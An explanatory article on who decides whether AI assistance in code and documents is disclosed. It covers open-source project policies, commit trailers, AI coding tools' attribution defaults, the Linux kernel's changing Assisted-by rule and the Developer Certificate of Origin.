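# Who decides whether AI's part in code and documents is disclosed: the user, the vendor or the regulator

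## What counts as disclosing AI's part in a work, and who can decide it?

Disclosure of AI assistance is a statement that an AI system helped to make a work, such as a computer program, a journal article or a company report. The person responsible for the work makes the statement, or someone else does on their behalf. It can be a sentence in a covering note, a line in a program's stored history or a label on a published page. The rules are very new. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 92 files in which popular open-source projects (projects whose code anyone may read, reuse and offer changes to) set out their policy on AI. Only 8 of the files dated from 2025, and the other 84 dated from 2026.

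Several parties can decide whether AI's part in a work is disclosed. The user can write a disclosure statement or leave it out. The vendor, the company that supplies the AI tool, can build the tool to add one. A body that accepts work, such as a software project, a journal, a court or an online store, can reject work without one. A legislature can require disclosure by law.

Suppose a developer, Ines, finds that a program she relies on crashes. She gives the problem to an AI agent, a system that edits files and runs commands on its own. The agent writes a 200-line patch (a set of changes to the code) and a two-page report on the cause of the crash and how the patch fixes it. Ines corrects parts of both and submits them to the open-source project that maintains the program.

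### Credit, responsibility, disclosure and marks

People arguing about work like this tend to confuse four things. Authorship is about credit, including whose name the patch carries and who can claim copyright in it. Accountability is about who answers for the patch if it breaks something. Disclosure is what Ines tells other people about the agent's part. A provenance mark is a sign in or on the work that records where it came from. People can read some marks, but only software can read others, such as watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a text's wording.

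A single line in a patch can serve four purposes, so it is understandable that people confuse them. Listing the agent as "co-author" gives it credit, suggests that it shares responsibility, shows reviewers that AI was used and leaves a lasting record of that use.

Kubernetes, a large open-source project for running software across many computers, treated the four separately in April 2026. According to Cosgrove, in *[ANNOUNCEMENT] Updates to the AI usage policy*, contributors must disclose AI use in the description of what they submit, but they may not list an AI tool as co-author or add an "assisted-by" line to the code's history. She wrote that an AI tool cannot be a co-author because it cannot sign the licence agreement that the project needs from every contributor, and that an "assisted-by" line would let a vendor advertise that Kubernetes uses and endorses its product. A single sentence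 of disclosure is enough, according to Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026), and the human contributor stays responsible for every change. Under these rules, Ines discloses the AI use, takes credit and responsibility for the code, and adds no mark of the AI to its history.

Responsibility for a work doesn't always come with credit for it either. Ines may answer for all 200 lines and still hold no copyright in most of them. The US Copyright Office expects an applicant who has mixed AI-generated text into a larger work to claim only the portions that a human wrote, according to guidance quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post.

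People can also disclose that they used AI without marking the parts it made. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) covered 23,065 recorded changes in 203 student software projects. Some students named an AI tool in their project's introductory file, but none of the changes carried a co-author line from an AI agent.

How much help counts is harder to decide, and projects draw the line in different places. The *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which govern contributions to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, apply when a tool created "a meaningful amount of content". They exclude spelling fixes, automatic completion of names and reformatting. They cover a file that an assistant generated and a person then cleaned up by hand, as well as a description of the change that a chatbot wrote. If a tool found the bug, the contributor should mention that too.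 Hora and colleagues report that the game engine Godot uses a rougher test, which presumes that a change of under 15 lines is trivial. The image-processing project kornia asks contributors to choose between "human-written", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated", and concedes that the border between the last two is fuzzy. Ines's patch would count under all these tests, even after her corrections.

### Commits, trailers and pull requests

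Programmers usually keep their code in Git, a program that stores the history of every change. Each recorded change is a commit, and Git saves it with the author's name and a message. The message opens with a subject line, and a longer explanation may follow. At the end there may be trailers, structured lines which the manual for Git compares to the headers of an e-mail. Ines's commit message might look like this:

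```
Fix crash when the settings file is empty

The parser read the first line without checking that
there was one. Fall back to the default settings instead.

Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Ines Moreau <ines@example.com>
```

"LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI system behind coding agents. The Assisted-by trailer records provenance, and here it follows the form that the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page prescribed in September 2026. The Signed-off-by trailer is for accountability. By adding it, Ines affirms the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that she has the right to submit the code. A third trailer, Co-authored-by, shares credit. Trailers are much older than AI agents, and software can identify them easily.

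Ines offers her commit to the project by opening a pull request, a proposal that the project adopt one or more commits. The maintainers, who review contributions and decide what goes in, read the pull request's description and discuss it with her. Some projects, including the Linux kernel, do this by e-mail, with a cover letter in place of the description.

Whether AI use is disclosed in a commit trailer or in a pull request description determines who learns of it. Kubernetes' *Pull Request Process* explains that comments on a pull request do not enter the commit history, whereas commit messages are the "permanent record" of the change. A sentence in the description therefore reaches the reviewers and few others, while a trailer stays with the code's history. Linux kernel developers have recently moved from the trailer to the description. They agreed in October 2026 to drop the Assisted-by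 requirement, according to a report by the news site LWN that LPAR quotes, but maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch and suggested saying so in the cover letter. The current version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page has no section on the tag, but it still bars AI agents from signing off and holds the human submitter fully responsible.

### From generation to publication

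Who can add, change or remove a mark depends on the stage the work has reached. The vendor has its best chance to add one when the agent generates the patch and the report, since it can have the tool watermark the report or put a visible line at its foot before Ines sees it. Ines has some say too, because agents follow instructions. In the discussion under Corbet's *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026), a proposal to shorten the kernel's tag, the developer Konstantin Ryabitsev described how easily he had taught an agent to note what it had done, such as design, code generation and tests. The project can also influence this step. Hora and colleagues found that the machine-learning project shap keeps a file instructing Anthropic's Claude to track whether it wrote code independently, carried out the user's directions or only gave advice.

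Ines edits the patch alone. She can delete any visible disclosure, and heavy rewriting may erase a hidden one. Her edits can also make a truthful "AI-generated" label false, as when she replaces 150 of the patch's 200 lines.

Ines saves the patch by making a commit, and an agent may make the commit and write its message for her. Many agents add a Co-authored-by trailer naming themselves unless the user changes the setting. Ines can reword the message before anyone else sees it, if she checks it. The report has no commit message unless she stores it with the code. Otherwise, the only record of the agent's part is whatever the agent wrote into the text and whatever her writing software records in the file.

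Once Ines submits her work, the project decides whether to accept it, and projects are stricter about prose than about code. Of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues classified, 14.9% forbid AI-written code, but 27.8% forbid AI in comments, discussions and other communication. The database project DuckDB, for example, warns that it may hide comments it believes AI wrote. So a project may well accept Ines's patch with a one-line disclosure but refuse to read her report, even if she discloses AI's part in it.

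At publication, the maintainers merge the commit into the project's code, and they too can change the message. Corbet noted in July 2026 that at least one kernel maintainer was stripping Assisted-by tags from patches before applying them, although the kernel's rules required the tags. The disclosure in those patches would therefore be missing from the published history, even though the contributor had followed the rules. Reviewers may also ask for several commits to be combined ("squashing"), and whoever does this by hand writes a new message. After the merge, a trailer is hard to remove because editing a commit's message changes its Git identifier and that of every commit built on it. The report's label is much easier to remove, because anyone who copies the text to another page can leave the label out.

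### Who can decide, and how they collide

Each of the four ways of deciding has force for a different reason. Where no rule applies, the choice rests on the user's own judgement. Python's developers come close to this, since they appreciate disclosure in the pull request but do not require it. A vendor's default works through inertia, because it is what the tool does unless the user changes a setting. If Ines never reads her commit messages, she may disclose the agent's part, or fail to disclose it, without having decided to.

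A project that requires disclosure enforces the rule by threatening to refuse contributions that break it. The kernel's old documentation warned that omitting the tag might impede a patch's acceptance. The developer Jeff Layton proposed deleting that passage in July 2026. But the rule still depends on what contributors choose to report, which in practice left much of the decision with the user. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the run-up to Linux 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much wider. Many contributors did not know of the rule, and others left the tag out on purpose.

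A legal duty to disclose binds people whether or not they want anyone to accept their work, and a regulator can punish a breach. The law can also divide duties between different people, as the EU AI Act does by placing some on vendors and others on those who publish.

If Ines wrote the patch at work, her employer may have chosen the tool, fixed its settings and told staff what to disclose. Cosgrove acknowledged that some companies now require staff to use an AI coding assistant and to disclose it in certain ways, but Kubernetes did not change its rule for them. If Ines's employer requires an Assisted-by trailer in every commit, she cannot satisfy both the company and Kubernetes with the same commit, so she would have to remove the trailer before submitting or get an exemption.

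Vendors' defaults and projects' conditions collide just as directly. Suppose that the agent adds its usual Co-authored-by trailer and Ines leaves it alone. Three projects in the survey by Hora and colleagues would treat that commit in different ways:

- Apache Kafka, a data-streaming system, asks for such a trailer, so she has complied.
- RustPython, a version of the Python language, wants an Assisted-by trailer with the names of the agent and the model, and tells contributors not to use Co-authored-by.
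- Requests, a widely used Python library, orders contributors to remove any AI co-author tags and take ownership of every line.

Several rules can also apply at once without conflicting. The project behind FreeCAD, a design program, asks for disclosure in both the pull request and the commit trailers, so a contributor there could satisfy both a company that demands trailers and a project that demands a written statement.

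### Private, submitted and published work

The strength of anyone's claim to be told about AI's part in a work depends on where the work ends up. If Ines runs the patch only on her own computer and keeps the report as notes, no organization has to accept the work and nobody else reads it. Unless her employer has a rule, only the vendor's default and her own preference matter, and a mark informs only her.

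Once Ines submits the work, reviewers spend time on it and are free to refuse it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how open-source projects govern AI contributions, treats disclosure mainly as a help to these reviewers, who can then judge how much scrutiny a patch needs without investigating how the contributor made it. For the contributor, disclosure means extra reporting and perhaps a cooler reception. A maintainer who has doubts can ask Ines directly to explain a line, and can close the pull request if she cannot.

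Readers of published work may arrive years later, when Ines has moved on, and see only what the history or the page still contains. Their reasons for wanting a mark differ from a reviewer's. Corbet (2026), in *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, recalled two reasons kernel developers had given for recording the exact model: to find the affected commits if a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He would not guess whether either would prove useful. PeskyPotato (2026), in *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits*, wants trailers to help avoid projects that rely heavily on AI, and thinks a note in a merge request (another name for a pull request) would probably get lost.

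Work can also move from one setting to another with its marks intact. If Ines keeps a project private for a year and then publishes it with its full history, every trailer her agent added becomes public too, including those she never noticed.

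## What do AI coding tools record by default, and who can switch it off?

The best-known coding agents name themselves as co-authors of the commits they make by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the command-line version of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, all do this by adding a Co-authored-by trailer to the commit message. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a similar setting for Copilot, but it is off by default. Microsoft tried turning it on by default in the spring of 2026, and developers soon complained that the editor was crediting Copilot in commits where it had played no part.

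### How the mark gets into a commit

Claude Code gets its mark into a commit by telling the model to write it. Before Ines asks for anything, the program has given the model instructions on how to write commits and pull requests, along with the attribution lines to use. When she tells the agent to commit her patch, the model composes the message, puts the trailer at the end and runs Git's commit command. If she has it open the pull request too, it adds "Generated with Claude Code" to the description. Anthropic gives the default trailer in its settings reference. With the model Claude Sonnet 5, it comes out as:

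```
Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

Codex also relies on instructions, according to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, an independent guide from March 2026. OpenAI's developers first tried editing each commit message with a hook, a script that Git runs automatically at a set point. The version they adopted in February 2026 instead asks the model to write the trailer, which it nearly always does, though nothing enforces this.

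A trailer of this kind shows that an agent made the commit, but not who wrote the code. If Codex writes all 200 lines of the patch and Ines types the commit command herself, the commit will carry no trailer. It would normally carry one if she had written every line and asked the agent only to commit them.

The model's name in the trailer can mislead too. Claude Code names the model in use at the moment of the commit. If a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job) makes the commit, the trailer names the subagent's model. So if Ines does most of the work with one model and switches to a cheaper one before committing, only the cheaper one appears. If the first model proved faulty, a search for its commits, one of the uses kernel developers had in mind for model names, would miss her patch. The default Codex trailer doesn't name a model. A user can add a name to the text,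 but it stays the same when the user changes models.

VS Code tries to detect whether Copilot contributed to the code, and it can add the trailer itself when the user commits. This means it can label AI-written code that a person commits by hand, which an instruction to an agent can't do. But detection errors can cause the trailer to be left out or added wrongly.

GitHub also runs a cloud version of Copilot that works in the background on tasks people assign to it. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), Git records Copilot as the commit's author and the human who assigned the task as co-author, the reverse of the usual order. Since March 2026, the commit message has also included an Agent-Logs-Url trailer, a permanent link to the log of the agent's session, which helps reviewers understand why Copilot made a change.

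### Defaults and off switches

GitHub documents a single on-off setting for AI attribution in the command-line version of Copilot. Claude Code lets the user change each part of its attribution separately, and Codex lets the user replace its commit trailer with any text.

| Tool | Default mark | How a user turns it off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Trailer naming the model; a line in the pull request description; a link to the session if it ran in the cloud or under remote control | Set `attribution` to `false` |
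| Codex (as of March 2026) | `Co-authored-by: Codex <noreply@openai.com>` | Set `commit_attribution` to an empty string |
| Copilot, command-line version | Co-authored-by trailer | Set `includeCoAuthoredBy` to `false` |
| VS Code, when the user commits in the editor | None | `git.addAICoAuthor` is already `off`; the values `chatAndAgent` and `all` turn it on |

Users can easily change all of these settings once they know about them. But the Codex setting is in a text file that many users have no other reason to open, and the guide notes that engineers have to know it exists.

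Claude Code users who turned off attribution with the older `includeCoAuthoredBy` setting can turn part of it back on by accident. The setting is deprecated but still works. But if a user later writes a custom commit trailer with the newer `attribution` setting, Claude Code ignores the old one, and the "Generated with Claude Code" line returns to pull requests. Setting `attribution` to `false` avoids this, but versions before 2.1.281 reject that value and skip the whole settings file that contains it. For those versions, Anthropic tells users to blank the commit and pull request texts and switch off the session link separately.

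Ines can also leave the settings alone and write a standing instruction to the agent, for example in the CLAUDE.md file that Claude Code reads. The program's instructions to the model give a user's attribution instructions precedence over the default lines. If a project requires an Assisted-by trailer, she can ask for that in place of the usual one.

### Employers and projects

An employer can lock Claude Code's attribution setting for its staff. The setting can go in the user's personal file, a file shared by everyone on a project, a private file for one project, or the "managed" settings that an organization deploys. Nothing overrides the managed settings, according to Anthropic's guide to how the settings combine, and the user's own instructions to the agent no longer take precedence over an attribution line that the employer has set there.

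A company can use this power to require the trailer on every commit, so that it has a record of where AI was used, or to remove it, so that customers don't see which tools its staff prefer. In both cases Ines no longer controls what the agent writes, but she can still reword the message before she submits the patch. A company that needs a reliable record would therefore have to check the finished commits as well.

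Codex gave employers less control, at least in March 2026. OpenAI lets administrators enforce some settings, but according to the guide, `commit_attribution` was not one of them. The guide recommends putting the setting in a file that the whole team shares, but says a user's personal file might override it. As a fallback, it suggests a hook that adds the Codex trailer to every commit. The hook would mark every commit Codex contributed to, but it would also wrongly credit Codex for commits that people wrote entirely by themselves.

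Software projects can use some of these settings too. Some projects forbid trailers written by tools, and could include a shared Claude Code settings file that removes them. That file would override a contributor's personal settings, so the contributor wouldn't have to remember the rule, but it wouldn't override an employer's managed settings. Projects can't do this with the command-line Copilot, because it silently ignores the attribution setting in a project's shared file.

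Anthropic made an exception to default attribution for its own employees. Claude Code source code that the company accidentally published in March 2026 included a mode that omits AI attribution when employees work in public repositories. Its stated purpose was to keep internal information, such as model code names, from leaking. However, Anthropic could have hidden code names without hiding the use of AI, and a project that relied on the default trailer to identify AI-assisted work would have missed these contributions.

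### The VS Code affair

Microsoft introduced the `git.addAICoAuthor` setting with `off` as its default. A user who wanted Copilot credited could choose `chatAndAgent`, which covers code from Copilot's chat and agent features, or `all`, which also covers the completions Copilot offers as the user types.

On April 16, 2026, Microsoft's developers merged a change that made `all` the default. Rudra, writing for It's FOSS, reports that they published no release note about it. Press accounts differ on which versions of the editor were affected, but according to Microsoft's chronology in issue 314311 in the VS Code repository, the new default arrived in version 1.117. A bug also caused the editor to credit Copilot for work done without it. Microsoft narrowed the default to `chatAndAgent` in version 1.118, and the journalists who tested that version for heise online's *WTF* found the same value on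 their machine. Microsoft then returned the default to `off` and corrected the faulty detection, in a fix that Rudra expected to reach users with version 1.119.

Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologised for turning the feature on without enough scrutiny. He denied any "ill intent by evil corporation" and said Microsoft wanted to support a feature some customers expected for AI-generated code. He added that many similar tools did the same.

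Comparing VS Code with similar tools is only partly fair. Claude Code and the command-line Copilot mark commits that their agents make, whereas VS Code was marking commits that people made themselves, based on a guess about where the code came from. A person who asks an agent to commit can expect it to contribute to the message, but someone who types a message and commits it themselves has reason to think the message is finished.

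Developers complained about both the false credit and the lack of warning. Several told Microsoft that the trailer named Copilot when they had not used it. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a developer who never wanted such trailers and said the change was not immediately visible to the user. The developer worried about appearing to use an AI tool that their company had not approved. An employee might have trouble disproving such a false disclosure, since it would be in a commit under their own name.

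Even customers who wanted the feature had reason to object to the bug. If a company keeps trailers as a record of AI use and the editor adds some at random, nobody can tell from the history alone which ones are accurate. Turning the setting off afterwards doesn't correct commits that people have already published.

Returning `git.addAICoAuthor` to `off` may not have stopped VS Code from crediting Copilot in commits by default. VS Code now runs Copilot's agent sessions through a separate component called the agent host. Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's notes for version 1.145, released on November 4, lists a new setting that turns off Copilot's Co-authored-by trailer there. This suggests that agent sessions were adding their own trailer regardless of the older setting. If so, VS Code now adds a trailer by default to commits made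 by an agent but not to those made by a person.

### What defaults do to the public record

*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) has the largest set of figures on how programmers credit different AI tools. It covers 14,300 GitHub commits from 7,393 repositories, made between January 2023 and late 2025. Of these, 29.5% explicitly credited an AI tool with producing or helping with the work. The rate was 80.5% among commits that named Claude and 9.0% among those that named Copilot.

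Kraishan found the commits by searching GitHub for the names of AI tools and for phrases such as "AI-assisted". The study can't measure how common AI use is, because a programmer who used Copilot every day and never mentioned it would not appear in the sample. The abstract reports "widespread AI usage" in 95.2% of commits, but this is the share that mention AI in a sample selected for such mentions.

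Kraishan then sorted the commits using 77 text patterns. Explicit attributions, such as "generated by Copilot", appeared in 4,215 commits, and softer acknowledgements, such as "ChatGPT helped", in 142. The largest group, with 9,260 commits, mentioned a tool without crediting it. Kraishan's example is "Adding Copilot support". Someone who writes that is building a feature that works with Copilot, and may not have used AI to build it. The remaining 70% therefore can't all be people hiding their AI use, so the 29.5% isn't the share of AI users who disclose it.

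The classifier seems to have worked fairly well. It agreed with a human reader on 91 of 100 test commits, and most of its mistakes came from ambiguous messages, such as those where "copilot" could mean either the thing being fixed or the tool that fixed it. The make-up of the sample is a bigger problem. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results for each search term, so the number of commits from each tool depends partly on that limit and on how many search terms were used for the tool. The sample includes 3,740 Claude commits, which account for about 71% of all explicit attributions. Only about 12% of the other commits that mentioned AI had explicit attributions.

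Kraishan attributes the gap between Claude and Copilot to their users' different cultures. On this account, Anthropic's emphasis on transparency encouraged Claude's users to disclose, while Copilot's place inside the editor made its suggestions feel like an ordinary part of typing. Kraishan treats disclosure as a strategy, with developers choosing how much to reveal to manage what others think of them.

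The tools' defaults offer a simpler explanation, although the study did not test it. Claude Code was adding its trailer automatically by June 2025, according to the blog post *Customizing Claude Code Commit Authorship with includeCoAuthoredBy* (2025). In late 2025, its standard commit text also included "Generated with Claude Code", which closely resembles the phrases that the study counted as explicit. Copilot users in VS Code generally had to write any credit themselves. Many of the Claude commits may therefore credit the tool only because users left the default setting on, not because they decided to disclose its use.

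The timing also fits this explanation. Explicit attribution was close to zero in early 2024 and still only 6.0% in July 2025, then jumped to 58.9% in September and settled at around 40%. It seems more likely that Claude commits came to make up a larger part of the sample than that norms shifted across the profession. The rate for Claude was high throughout, while the rate for Copilot had reached only 7.4% by late 2025 and should have risen further if norms had shifted. Kraishan describes the jump as a rapid change in norms, but lists increased use of Claude among the likely causes.

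There may still be a difference in culture. People who prefer disclosure may choose Claude Code, or may see less reason to remove a trailer they find there. A change of default would better separate the effect of culture from that of the default setting, because the tool and its users would stay the same. Microsoft made such a change when it switched VS Code to `all`, but Kraishan's data had ended several months earlier, and the bug would have spoiled the comparison anyway.

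The study also looked at how people responded to explicit attribution, using the 3,239 commits it could link to a pull request with records of comments and reviews. For commits with explicit attribution, 38.4% of comments contained a question, against 31.2% for commits that only mentioned a tool. Commits with explicit attribution also drew more comments, an average of 3.68 against 3.05. Kraishan classes the difference in questions as small and the difference in comments as negligible. The number of reviews did not differ significantly, and the tone of the comments was close to neutral in both groups.

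These differences are weak evidence that disclosure itself brings more scrutiny. Only 311 of the pull requests had explicit attribution, and the 2,897 in the comparison group include changes like "Adding Copilot support", which reviewers might discuss differently for reasons unrelated to disclosure. A better study would compare disclosed AI work with similar undisclosed work, which a search for tool names can't find. Kraishan acknowledges that the study can't establish cause and effect, and recommends experiments that vary the wording of the attribution.

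It is also unclear whose behaviour the figures describe. According to the paper, the sample includes only repositories created before 2023 with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users who like a project). Yet one of its tables puts 92.8% of the commits in repositories with fewer than 100 stars. The paper also contradicts itself on age, since its results count 12,283 commits from repositories created between 2023 and 2025, while the same table puts 64.0% of the commits in repositories at least three years old. Small projects often have few reviewers or none, so the results may be a poor guide to how the maintainers of a large project such as Kubernetes would receive a patch that disclosed AI's help.

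## What does a contributor certify when signing off AI-assisted code?

A contributor who adds a Signed-off-by line to a patch certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit it under the project's licence, not that they typed it. Projects disagree about whether anyone can honestly certify this for code from an AI model. The Linux kernel's developers accept such code if a person signs off on it. The developers of QEMU, a hardware emulator, banned it in June 2025 because they could not see how a contributor would meet the certificate's terms.

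### The certificate and the sign-off

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed the Developer Certificate of Origin in May 2004. The year before, the software company SCO Group had sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put code from Unix, an older operating system, into Linux. Torvalds wanted a record of who had vouched for each patch and who had handled it, so that developers could answer such claims more easily. Many other projects have since adopted the certificate.

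It has four clauses. A contributor must meet at least one of the first three and always accepts the fourth:

- **(a)** The contributor created the work, wholly or in part, and has the right to submit it under the licence shown in the file.
- **(b)** The work is based on earlier work that, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets the contributor submit it, with any changes, under the same terms.
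- **(c)** Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave the work directly to the contributor, who has not changed it.
- **(d)** The contributor understands that the work is public, and that others may keep and pass on a record of it indefinitely, including the contributor's personal details.

None of the clauses covers the quality of the code or the tools behind it. Signing doesn't transfer copyright to the project either.

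A patch often collects more than one sign-off. The patch that changed the kernel's AI tag in July 2026, for example, has two. Christian Brauner wrote it and signed first. Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, signed when he applied it. Brauner could certify his own work under clause (a), and Corbet could rely on clause (c) because Brauner had already certified it. Three other developers added Reviewed-by trailers, which record that they examined the patch and found it acceptable but don't certify anyone's right to submit it. If the first person in such a chain is wrong about that right, everyone who relied on clause (c) is wrong too.

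A sign-off is weak evidence that the person named in it has read the patch. Git adds the trailer automatically when the commit command includes the sign-off option, so an agent running that command on Ines's computer would sign in her name. The name doesn't have to be a legal one either, as Blake (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation: coding-assistants*, conceded after other kernel developers corrected an earlier message. Blake had proposed an optional "Acted-By" trailer for the kernel, backed by a digital signature calculated from the project's files, but withdrew the proposal. Kernel developers send patches by e-mail and apply them to whatever version of the code is current, which would have made most of these signatures invalid.

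### The clauses applied to AI output

Clause (a) seems the natural one for Ines, but it doesn't define "created". If the word means what authorship means in US copyright law, she created only the parts she wrote or reworked herself. That is enough here, since the clause accepts work created "in part" by the contributor and she corrected some of the patch. She might not have met the clause if she had submitted the agent's output unchanged. If "created" has a looser meaning, she created the whole patch by describing the problem, directing the agent and choosing what to keep.

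She must also have the right to submit the patch under the project's licence. If nobody owns the copyright in the agent's lines, nobody can use copyright to stop her from submitting them, but the project may be unable to enforce its licence over those lines. The kernel uses version 2 of the GPL, which lets people change and distribute the code as long as they pass on the same freedoms, and those terms are enforceable because of copyright law. LPAR argues that if nobody can tell which parts of Linux an AI wrote, nobody will be able to claim US copyright in it, and companies will be free to make it proprietary.

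This goes too far, because the kernel contains decades of code that people wrote, and a missing AI label doesn't cancel their copyright. The worry is more reasonable for a new file that an agent wrote almost entirely, because someone suing over a GPL breach might struggle to show which lines a person contributed. Even then, Ines's certificate could be true, because it covers only her right to submit the code and not the project's ability to stop others from misusing it.

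The licence status of the agent's code is harder to certify. Suppose 40 of the 200 lines closely match a program with an incompatible licence. Clause (a) contains no "to the best of my knowledge", so Ines's statement that she has the right to submit the patch would be false even if she didn't know about the match. Clause (b) makes more allowance for honest mistakes about a licence, but it was written for people who know what earlier work they are using. Ines has never seen the other program, so she has no belief about its licence that could be mistaken.

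Ines also cannot treat the agent as the previous person in the chain. Clause (c) requires that another person has already made the certification, and the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page bars agents from signing off because "only humans can legally certify" the certificate. Ines therefore has to certify the agent's code herself, under (a) or (b).

Clause (d) is easy to meet, but the permanent public record that contributors accept under it can include their prompts. The Linux kernel's guidelines on tool-generated content ask contributors to include their prompts when a short set of them produced most of the code, and to summarise them after a longer session. If Ines pasted a customer's error log into the agent and then copied her prompts into the commit message, the log would become permanently public too.

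### When a model reproduces existing code

Language models can reproduce passages of their training data nearly word for word. In July 2021 the programmer Armin Ronacher showed GitHub Copilot reproducing a routine for calculating inverse square roots from the video game Quake III Arena, including the original programmers' comments. Copilot then added the wrong licence notice. The game's source code is available under the GPL, on terms compatible with the kernel's. A contributor who knew where the routine came from could therefore have submitted it under clause (b) with the correct notice, but one who trusted Copilot's notice would have certified it under the wrong licence.

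Ines's patch is less likely to contain such a match, because most of it deals with one program's own settings file. The risk is greater when she asks for something self-contained that many people have written before, such as a compression routine. Even open-source code can be unsafe to copy, because the kernel accepts only code compatible with version 2 of the GPL. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, considers the widely used Apache License 2.0 incompatible with that version.

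If a copyright owner found a match, Ines's sign-off would not protect the project. Under US law, people can infringe copyright without knowing it, so the owner could make a claim against those who distribute the program as well as against her. The maintainers would probably have to remove or rewrite the code, along with anything built on it. They would know from the sign-off to ask Ines where the code came from, but she might only be able to say that the agent wrote it.

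A contributor can reduce the risk of signing off copied code by searching for distinctive passages and by using Copilot's option to block suggestions that match public code on GitHub. Both methods can miss a copy that has been reworded or whose original isn't public. Careful review, her main duty under the kernel's rules, is much better at finding mistakes than at finding copies, because copied code may work perfectly.

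The kernel's original AI tag named the model, so developers could have used it to trace commits after a copyright ruling, as Corbet recalled. They gave up this option in two steps during 2026.

### How the Linux kernel made and changed its rule

Kernel developers first argued about whether AI needed its own rule. In July 2025, Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs: submitting-patches*, proposed that contributors disclose automatically generated code in the commit message. Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that the kernel had long accepted automatically formatted code, documentation and tests from other tools without requiring disclosure.

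The maintainers discussed the question at their 2025 summit in Tokyo, where the kernel developer Sasha Levin asked them for a documented consensus. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the outcome was that a human had to be accountable for every patch, purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. Torvalds doubted that the kernel needed a dedicated disclosure tag and suggested using the body of the commit message.

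Levin's draft of December 2025, *[PATCH v2] docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, added a notice to the kernel's documentation that AI assistants must read the new rules before contributing. This is practical because an agent that reads the documentation can follow an instruction not to sign off even if its user has never heard of the rule. But the notice doesn't stop users from telling their agents to ignore it. Torvalds made a similar point in January 2026, when Lorenzo Stoakes wanted firmer language against low-quality AI patches. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), Torvalds answered that documentation would not solve the problem, because the people who send such patches don't label them.

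The rules came into force with Linux 7.0 in the spring of 2026. A contributor had to review all AI-generated code, make sure that it met the licensing requirements, sign off personally and take full responsibility. The Linux kernel's first version of the page also asked for a trailer with the tool, the model version and any specialised analysis programs:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
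```

Brauner's patch of July 1 replaced the first part with "LLM". He wrote that naming models gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and added little or no useful information. Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* (2026), an earlier draft, argued that reviewers would still know from a bare tag to take special care. That is true for a reviewer deciding how to read a new patch, but a bare tag doesn't help someone trace one model's code years later. Corbet had explained that use of the tag, but he applied the change anyway.

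In the replies to Brauner's draft, *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* (2026), one developer wanted to go further and argued that reviewers need to know what the model did, which a contributor could explain in the cover letter. Another pointed out that nobody could enforce the tag, because a contributor could deny using AI if a maintainer confronted them over an obviously AI-written patch. The same developer said this had probably already happened among the kernel's memory-management developers.

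Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, defended the tag that month against a proposal to abolish it. In *Re: [PATCH] Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), he wrote that it was already useful for many patches in his areas. He said he could ask a contributor whom he suspected of leaving it out, and if they lied, "that's on them". The certificate also relies on a named person's word, since a maintainer usually can't check who has the right to submit a piece of code.

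By October he had changed his mind. The maintainers agreed to drop the tag at a meeting in Prague on October 8, and Levin sent a patch the next day to remove it from the documentation. Only about a tenth of recent changes carried it, whereas Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now used language models, according to Linux Stans. This doesn't mean that 90% of changes involved AI, but the tag was clearly missing most of those that did. Even if only half the changes had AI help, it would have identified about one in five of them. Corbet told the meeting to enforce the requirement or drop it. Torvalds thought that many people were ashamed to admit using AI, and feared that a compulsory tag would put them off the tools.

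Others disagreed. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful, and Laurent Pinchart argued on the mailing list that the project needed to state its expectations even if some contributors ignored them. In a reply quoted by Linuxiac, Torvalds refused to make "stupid rules" against using tools for particular jobs and sarcastically suggested that developers should also give up compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions.

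By early November 2026 the tag was no longer on the kernel's page, but the sign-off duties had not changed. The separate guidelines on tool-generated content let a maintainer ask how a model was trained. Ines probably couldn't answer, because the main AI vendors publish few details of their training data. A maintainer can reject her patch for that reason, but the kernel's rules don't require it.

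### Projects that refuse AI code

QEMU uses the same certificate, but its June 2025 policy tells contributors not to submit anything that contains or derives from AI-generated content. QEMU's developers reasoned that contributors must understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit, and that the law has not settled that status for a model's output. Training a model only on open-source code would not solve this, because some open-source licences are incompatible with QEMU's. The developers saw no clear way for a contributor to satisfy clauses (b) and (c).

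The ban covers only AI output included in the patch, so contributors may still use AI for research, debugging or analysis. Ines could ask an agent to find the cause of a crash in QEMU and then write the fix herself. The developers also invited proposals for exceptions and said the policy might change as the tools matured and the law became clearer.

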